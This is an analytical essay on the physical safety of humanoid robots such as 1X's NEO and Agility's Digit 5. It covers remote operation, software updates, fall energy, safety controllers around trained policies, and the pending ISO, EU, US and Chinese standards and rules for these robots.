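Figure's robots reportedly contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars at BMW. That is evidence that Figure 02 could do a repetitive job for months. It is weaker evidence that the robot would be safe in a home, because a family with a toddler can't decide who comes near it and train them, as a carmaker can.

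### NEO's light body and its human operators

1X has made several design choices that should reduce injuries. NEO is 168 centimetres tall but weighs only about 30 kilograms, roughly the same as the Unitree G1, which is much shorter. A soft polymer lattice covers its body. Its motors move the joints by pulling on synthetic tendons, which SlashGear says limit how much force the robot can exert by accident. A tendon drive can give way a little when the robot hits someone, whereas a stiff, heavily geared joint resists being pushed back, so the person has to absorb most of the blow.

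Low weight helps because a lighter robot has less kinetic energy at the same speed. Kinetic energy is *mv*²/2, so a 30-kilogram robot walking at 1.4 metres per second, the speed Mchunu lists for NEO, has about 29 joules. A 70-kilogram robot at that speed would have about 69.

Mchunu's figures, taken from 1X's specifications, also include a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second, though he notes that this has little independent confirmation. At that speed NEO would have about 580 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 20 times as much as when walking. NEO can also supposedly lift 70 kilograms, which takes almost 700 newtons, so its tendons cannot limit every movement to a gentle push. However, the listed payload for a single arm is only about 8 kilograms, and ordinary chores should need much less than the maximum force.

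1X also relies on human operators. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did. SlashGear reports that NEO will be able to do a range of common chores on arrival, and that owners can book a session in which a 1X employee takes control and teaches it other tasks. Owners can mark areas of the home that the robot must not enter.

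A remote operator can recognise a crawling baby and has the common sense that robots lack. Remote operation is probably NEO's best safeguard at present, though operators make mistakes too. The operator at the museum in Xiangyang misjudged the distance when a robot kicked a girl in the face. The connection can also be lost. According to SlashGear, a Tesla humanoid collapsed in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected.

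1X could not afford to keep this safeguard for long at the scale it plans. If each robot worked under human control for two hours a day, 1X would need 2,500 operators on eight-hour shifts for 10,000 robots, and 25,000 operators for 100,000 robots. Uber removed one of the two people in each test car to run more cars, and 1X will have a much stronger incentive to let its robots work alone.

### Changing a robot after testing it

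Home robots will largely switch from human control to autonomy after people have bought them. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well at first. A person might therefore control a buyer's robot when it arrives, and a trained policy might control it some months later. Even though the body would be the same, the robot's safety record under human control would be very weak evidence of its safety under the policy.

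Later updates raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A manufacturer can retrain the model on recordings from homes and send the new version to every robot over the internet. Retraining can change any of the robot's movements, so the version in someone's home may differ from the one that passed the tests, even though the owner has changed nothing.

Engineers can test each update, but rare dangers take a long time to rule out. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a robot endangers someone less than once in a million attempts at a task would take three million trials in which it endangers no one. At two minutes each, that is 100,000 hours. About 140 robots working day and night could finish in a month, but by then the next monthly update would be due, and they would have tested only one task in one set of conditions.

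Companies can reduce the risk of an update by sending it to 50 homes before sending it to 10,000, watching for trouble and restoring the old version if they find any. Companies also use updates to correct faults, so banning them would leave known dangers in people's homes. Waymo fixed its school-bus fault with an update, although an earlier update had introduced the fault.

A better protection is to keep the safety functions where model updates cannot change them. A separate safety controller could limit NEO to walking speed whatever the latest policy commanded. If the limit is part of the software that 1X updates, one faulty release could let a robot that had always walked start to run, with nearly 20 times the energy.

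In its factory announcement, 1X lists "safety-critical functions" among the tasks of the Nvidia computer that also runs the robot's AI, which gives some reason for concern. Running these functions inside the robot is better than depending on a remote data centre, because the robot can still react if the Wi-Fi fails. The announcement does not rule out a simpler backup controller, but a buyer would want to know whether there is one.

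### Brooks on hands and falling

Rodney Brooks, who in 2014 told people not to worry about malevolent robots, published a long critique of humanoids in September 2025. He thinks they are much further from useful than their makers claim. Scientific American quotes his estimate that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. It contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who in March 2025 called the remaining difficulty "a few-years-away problem".

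Brooks bases his argument on hands. Robots have been picking things up since 1961, yet most still use two parallel fingers or a suction cup. Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to train humanoids by showing them video of people at work. Brooks replies that video leaves out most of what a hand does, because people constantly adjust their grip in response to touch and force. He cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to only 1 to 3 centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel but not to fasten a button.

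Brooks also objects to what the robots learn. They learn a policy that maps sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas a person who reaches into a bag for keys seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He thinks researchers will need years to work out how to train a machine to do that, and more years to turn the result into a product.

Brooks has a competing interest, since his company makes wheeled robots for warehouses and he writes that investors ask him why he doesn't build humanoids. Some hardware has also improved since he wrote. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands for NEO with touch sensors and force control, which could supply some of the missing data. But Vargas adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

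Even if Brooks is right that useful home robots will take a long time to develop, a company can still quickly put clumsy ones into thousands of homes. 1X began selling NEO without waiting for the dexterity Brooks has in mind. A clumsy robot may also be more dangerous than a useful one, so slow progress supports the premise less than it seems to.

Brooks also worries about walking. When today's humanoids start to lose balance, they use powerful motors to push energy into their legs and stay upright. The legs release that energy into the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, they have nothing to push against, so they accelerate through the air and hit whatever is nearby.

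People who have stood next to a small humanoid may underestimate a large one. Brooks points out that doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by 2³, or 8, and its energy by at least as much. A falling robot releases energy *mgh*, where *m* is its mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *h* is the height through which its centre of mass drops. With eight times the mass and twice the height, the fall releases 16 times as much energy.

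He advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from any full-size walking robot, and notes that companies' videos rarely show anyone close to one. His calculation applies less to NEO because 1X has made it so light for its height. Still, a G1 of similar weight bloodied a man's nose when it thrashed on the ground. Few kitchens are also big enough for an owner to stay 3 metres from a robot unloading the dishwasher.

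Brooks predicts that nobody will certify walking robots for spaces they share with people until someone invents a much safer way for them to walk. His prediction is less reassuring for households because companies can sell them robots without that certification.

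## Standards and laws that apply before a humanoid is sold

An inspector needs a standard to certify a walking robot. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a guide that examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots. ISO had not published any of them when the guide was written. Companies can sell humanoids anyway, but the country and whether the robot is meant for a factory or a home determine what they have to show first, and to whom.

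### Two unfinished standards

ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need power to stay upright. In its proposal, ISO explained that its existing standards do not fully cover these robots. The standard for driverless factory trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories.

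ISO is writing a safety standard for factory humanoids, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*. It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. In September the committee was still reviewing it, and ISO's 89 voting member countries had yet to vote, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects ISO to publish the standard around May 2028, which she calls a fast schedule. If 1X keeps to its plans, its factory will be able to build more than 100,000 home humanoids a year before the standard is published.

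The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls completely. It would therefore not have applied to the humanoids that kicked children at an amusement park and a museum, and it will not apply to a NEO in a home.

ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for robots in homes. The edition in use dates from 2014, when hardly anyone expected to buy a humanoid. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a page from the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition.

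ISO's 2024 draft of the revision gives a good idea of what the new standard will cover. It goes through the hazards one at a time, and for most of them it covers safe design first, then safeguards, then warnings to the user, and finally how to check that these measures work. It includes clauses on robots that become unstable while travelling or after a collision, on limiting speed and force, and on "autonomous decisions and actions".

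Like the 2014 edition, the draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. NEO's listed running speed is 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour. If that figure is right, the standard would not cover NEO unless 1X limited its speed.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision avoids the hardest part of the problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that people and robots change each other's behaviour, so nobody can show that a home robot is safe by examining only the robot. For example, two people who meet in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side, and if one were a heavy robot, the other could get hurt. Lee says the revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictability and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement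 for dangers that arise between a person and a robot.

Lee's complaint about enforcement is a little unfair, because ISO standards are voluntary and enforcement is a job for governments. The revision also has some requirements. The 2024 draft includes a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform, and its clause on autonomous decisions has a part on verification. But Lee is right that requiring a hazard to be assessed is much weaker than requiring the robot to pass a test.

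He also asks whose way of walking a standard should treat as normal, and notes that the working groups don't systematically include older adults, the main intended users of many care robots. The distance formula for factory arms usually assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, which leaves extra distance for a frail 85-year-old but too little for a running child. The 2024 draft tells designers who use such figures to consider whether the figures suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children", but leaves the decision to the designers. Car crash tests use a few standard dummies to represent the range of people in cars, which is crude but gives carmakers a definite test to pass or fail.

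In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, fewer dealt with standards, and standards lagged behind the technology.

### When cutting the power makes things worse

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather ranks stability as the first safety concern with humanoids and says no current standard fully addresses it. Cutting the power makes a factory arm safe, but it makes a standing humanoid fall.

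Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid announced in 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it lost power while leaning by 5 degrees and fell like a rigid pole, it would hit the floor about 1.3 seconds later, with its top moving at 7.3 metres per second. The fall would release around 1,100 joules, nearly 40 times the kinetic energy of a walking NEO. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land less hard, but it could still injure someone underneath it.

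When Agility's Digit 5 detects a person at a distance, it can walk around them or wait. If the person comes very close, it can lower itself into a sitting position. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told TecnoAndroid that the company wanted graded responses instead of an off switch.

This is a sensible design, but the robot needs time to sit down. If sitting takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres before the robot has finished, so the robot has to start well before the person arrives.

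A humanoid needs a charged battery, working motors and functioning balance software to reach a safe state by sitting down. A factory arm reaches its safe state without any of these. The humanoid's balance software is therefore part of its safety system, and engineers have to show that it is as dependable as the switch on a factory gate.

Suppose a company wants a humanoid's trained balance policy to meet performance level *d*, which permits at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The policy has no known failure rates to calculate with, so by the 3/*n* rule the company would need about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. A thousand robots could do that in 125 days. A large company could afford this, but it would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the policy.

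Engineers can avoid part of this problem by putting the robot on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, or by making it so light and soft that a fall does little harm, as 1X has tried to do. But a wheeled base cannot climb stairs, and a light robot cannot safely lift much. Agility wants Digit to lift 23 kilograms repeatedly, so it has chosen a heavy robot and a complicated way of stopping it.

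### A trained policy inside fixed limits

The most persuasive modern version of the argument from careful engineering is that a verified safety controller can keep a robot's movements within safe limits, whatever its trained policy commands. Nobody can predict everything such a policy will do, but on this argument even a new, complicated and poorly understood policy wouldn't endanger anyone.

A limit on arm speed shows how this works. Many times a second:

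1. Sensors measure the distance between the robot's hand and the nearest person.
2. The safety controller calculates the highest safe speed for that distance.
3. If the policy has commanded a higher speed, the controller slows the movement without changing its path.
4. Sensors in the joints measure how fast the hand is really moving. If it is still too fast, the controller starts a protective stop.

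The controller can use the distance formula for factory arms to calculate the allowed speed from the distance to the nearest person. With the reaction time, braking and margin from the earlier example, the hand may move at up to 2.1 metres per second when that person is 3 metres away, 1.4 at 2 metres and 0.56 at 1 metre. It must stop when the person is within about half a metre.

If the policy, for reasons no one understands, swings the hand at 1.5 metres per second towards someone standing a metre away, the controller slows it to 0.56 metres per second and stops it if the gap closes. The lower speed cuts the hand's kinetic energy to about a seventh. An engineer can check the controller without knowing anything about the policy, by sending it the worst possible command at every distance. The maker can retrain the policy every month without repeating that check, provided the update cannot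 alter the controller.

A home robot that always stopped within half a metre of a person could never hand anyone a cup. At close range, it would need a rule that let it move slowly, perhaps at a quarter of a metre per second, and limited its force.

Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an independent testing company had certified its fixed industrial arm, which can move at up to 10 metres per second without a fence and adjusts its speed when it detects something nearby. All the arm's safety functions meet level *d*. The chief executive says the detection technology will work for robots "in any form", but the certificate is for an arm that does not have to balance.

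The argument is good and answers much of the worry about unpredictable policies, but it depends heavily on the first step, because the controller has to detect where people are. With a simple range sensor, the robot can slow down near any object as if it were a person. This needs no training and works well in a tidy factory, but in a kitchen the robot would slow down for every chair. Telling people from chairs usually takes a trained network, like the one that probably kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, so the safety system would then contain the unpredictable part.

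Makers can reduce this problem by having the robot slow down for anything it has not firmly identified as furniture. Most mistakes would then cause only delays. But those delays would add up in a crowded flat, and an owner who has paid $20,000 for the robot will want a faster setting.

### A hot pan on a low table

A safety controller can enforce a limit only on something it can measure:

| Hazard | What the controller has to measure | Protection |
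|---|---|---|
| A fast arm hits someone | Distance and speed | Good, if the sensors detect the person |
| A hand crushes someone's fingers | Force | Good, if the limit suits the person |
| The robot enters a room it should avoid | Position | Good, if the map is right |
| The robot falls on someone | Tilt and distance | Partial, because the robot may be unable to stop the fall |
| The robot leaves a hot pan near a child | Temperature, where the child is and what the child will do next | Poor |

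Suppose a robot carries a pan of hot oil from the stove to a low table. It walks slowly, puts the pan down gently and steps back, with nobody in the room. A minute later a three-year-old comes in, pulls the handle and is burned by the oil. The robot is standing still when this happens, and it has kept to every limit on speed, force and distance.

An engineer could add a rule against putting anything hotter than 60°C on a surface lower than 1.2 metres. This is a good rule because it needs only a temperature sensor and a height, and a colleague can understand it by reading it. But the robot may also leave a knife on the sofa, a bath running or a garden gate open, and each of those needs its own rule. Somebody has to think of each danger first, and Uber failed to do this for pedestrians who crossed the road away from crossings.

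Protection against dangers that nobody has listed depends on the decisions the robot's control policy makes, and testers can check only a sample of those. The clause on autonomous decisions in ISO's 2024 draft covers these dangers, and Lee's complaint about missing test methods matters most for them.

A factory can control what a humanoid carries and who comes near it much more than a household can. For a warehouse humanoid that moves plastic boxes among trained adults, limits on speed, force and distance probably cover most of the ways it could hurt someone, apart from falling. These limits cover a smaller share of the ways a home robot could hurt someone, and nobody has measured how much smaller.

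### European law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Le Fil Robotique notes that changes to the timetable of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, do not delay the Machinery Regulation.

Under the regulation, the maker assesses the risks, designs the machine to reduce them, collects the evidence in a technical file and signs a declaration that the machine meets the legal requirements. The maker then puts the CE mark on the machine. For most machines, nobody outside the company has to examine the file before the first sale. National authorities can ask to see the file later, for instance after an accident.

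Makers of factory arms can rely on ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard. Balancing robots have no harmonised standard yet, though DIN, the German standards institute, lists a planned European version of ISO 25785-1. Agility expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark and plans to give its first customers access in the first half of 2027, about a year before the standard is due. Agility will therefore have to justify the robot's sitting-down manoeuvre with its own evidence.

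The regulation requires an independent body to assess, before sale, safety functions that use machine learning and have what it calls "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This applies to the part of the machine that performs the safety function, so a trained policy that folds towels does not need outside assessment merely because it is trained. If a conventional safety controller supervises that policy, the maker may be able to certify the whole robot without outside assessment. If a trained network determines whether a person is close enough for the arm to slow down, the maker may need the independent body's assessment.

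This boundary seems reasonable for crushed fingers. It is much less useful for the hot pan, because the ordinary policy makes the dangerous decision in that case and the safety function is not involved.

The regulation is also open to dispute because it does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the customer's home clearly qualifies. But a maker could claim that a network trained in the laboratory and then frozen does not evolve, even though it is just as hard to interpret. If regulators accepted that claim, many of the systems that most need an outside check would not have to undergo one.

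The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A humanoid that goes on sale in spring 2027 will have to meet the machinery rules but not yet the AI Act's high-risk duties.

### Recalls in the United States

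American law focuses even more on what happens after the sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, does not approve products before they are sold. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet binding federal standards, but no comparable federal standard exists for a home humanoid, so its maker has much less to certify.

Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. Intertek names UL 3300 as a North American requirement for service robots, and techAU reports that Agility is contributing to ISO 25785-1 and to an American technical report on balancing robots. Franklin points out that such documents can become compulsory in practice, because customers and regulators may insist on certification. A carmaker that buys 500 humanoids can demand certification, since it employs safety engineers and is responsible for injuries to its workers, but a family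 buying one robot online doesn't have that bargaining power.

If a household product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, the company must tell the commission promptly, and a recall may follow. Software recalls can be quick. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars within two weeks, although similar incidents happened after the update. But the company first has to know about the defect. Robert Gruendel alleges that Figure had no system for recording near misses. A company without such a system could unknowingly keep selling a dangerous robot until somebody was hurt.

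### China's robot registry

China has gone furthest in tracking individual robots. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the country introduced a 29-digit identity code for every humanoid in May 2026. The state news agency describes the rule as "no code, no market access". Makers must recall robots when they discover a common defect, and no one may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot. By the end of May, more than 100 companies had joined and over 28,000 robots had codes.

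A registry makes recalls much easier, because the maker can find every affected machine. It may also help settle who was responsible for an accident. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee behind the system, told Xinhua that without reliable data it is hard to tell whether user error or a faulty product caused an accident.

But the code is more a way to identify a robot than evidence that it operates safely. Its four parts identify the country, company, model and individual robot, but not the software version, so a robot keeps the same code after an update that changes how it moves. The rules require a new test when a service company replaces a key component, but Xinhua's account mentions no such test after a maker retrains the control policy. Retraining can change the robot's behaviour far more than a new knee joint.

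China is still drafting its technical standards for humanoids. In August the industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects such as testing methods and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In June the ministry had already launched a programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, about two years before it expects to finish the standards.
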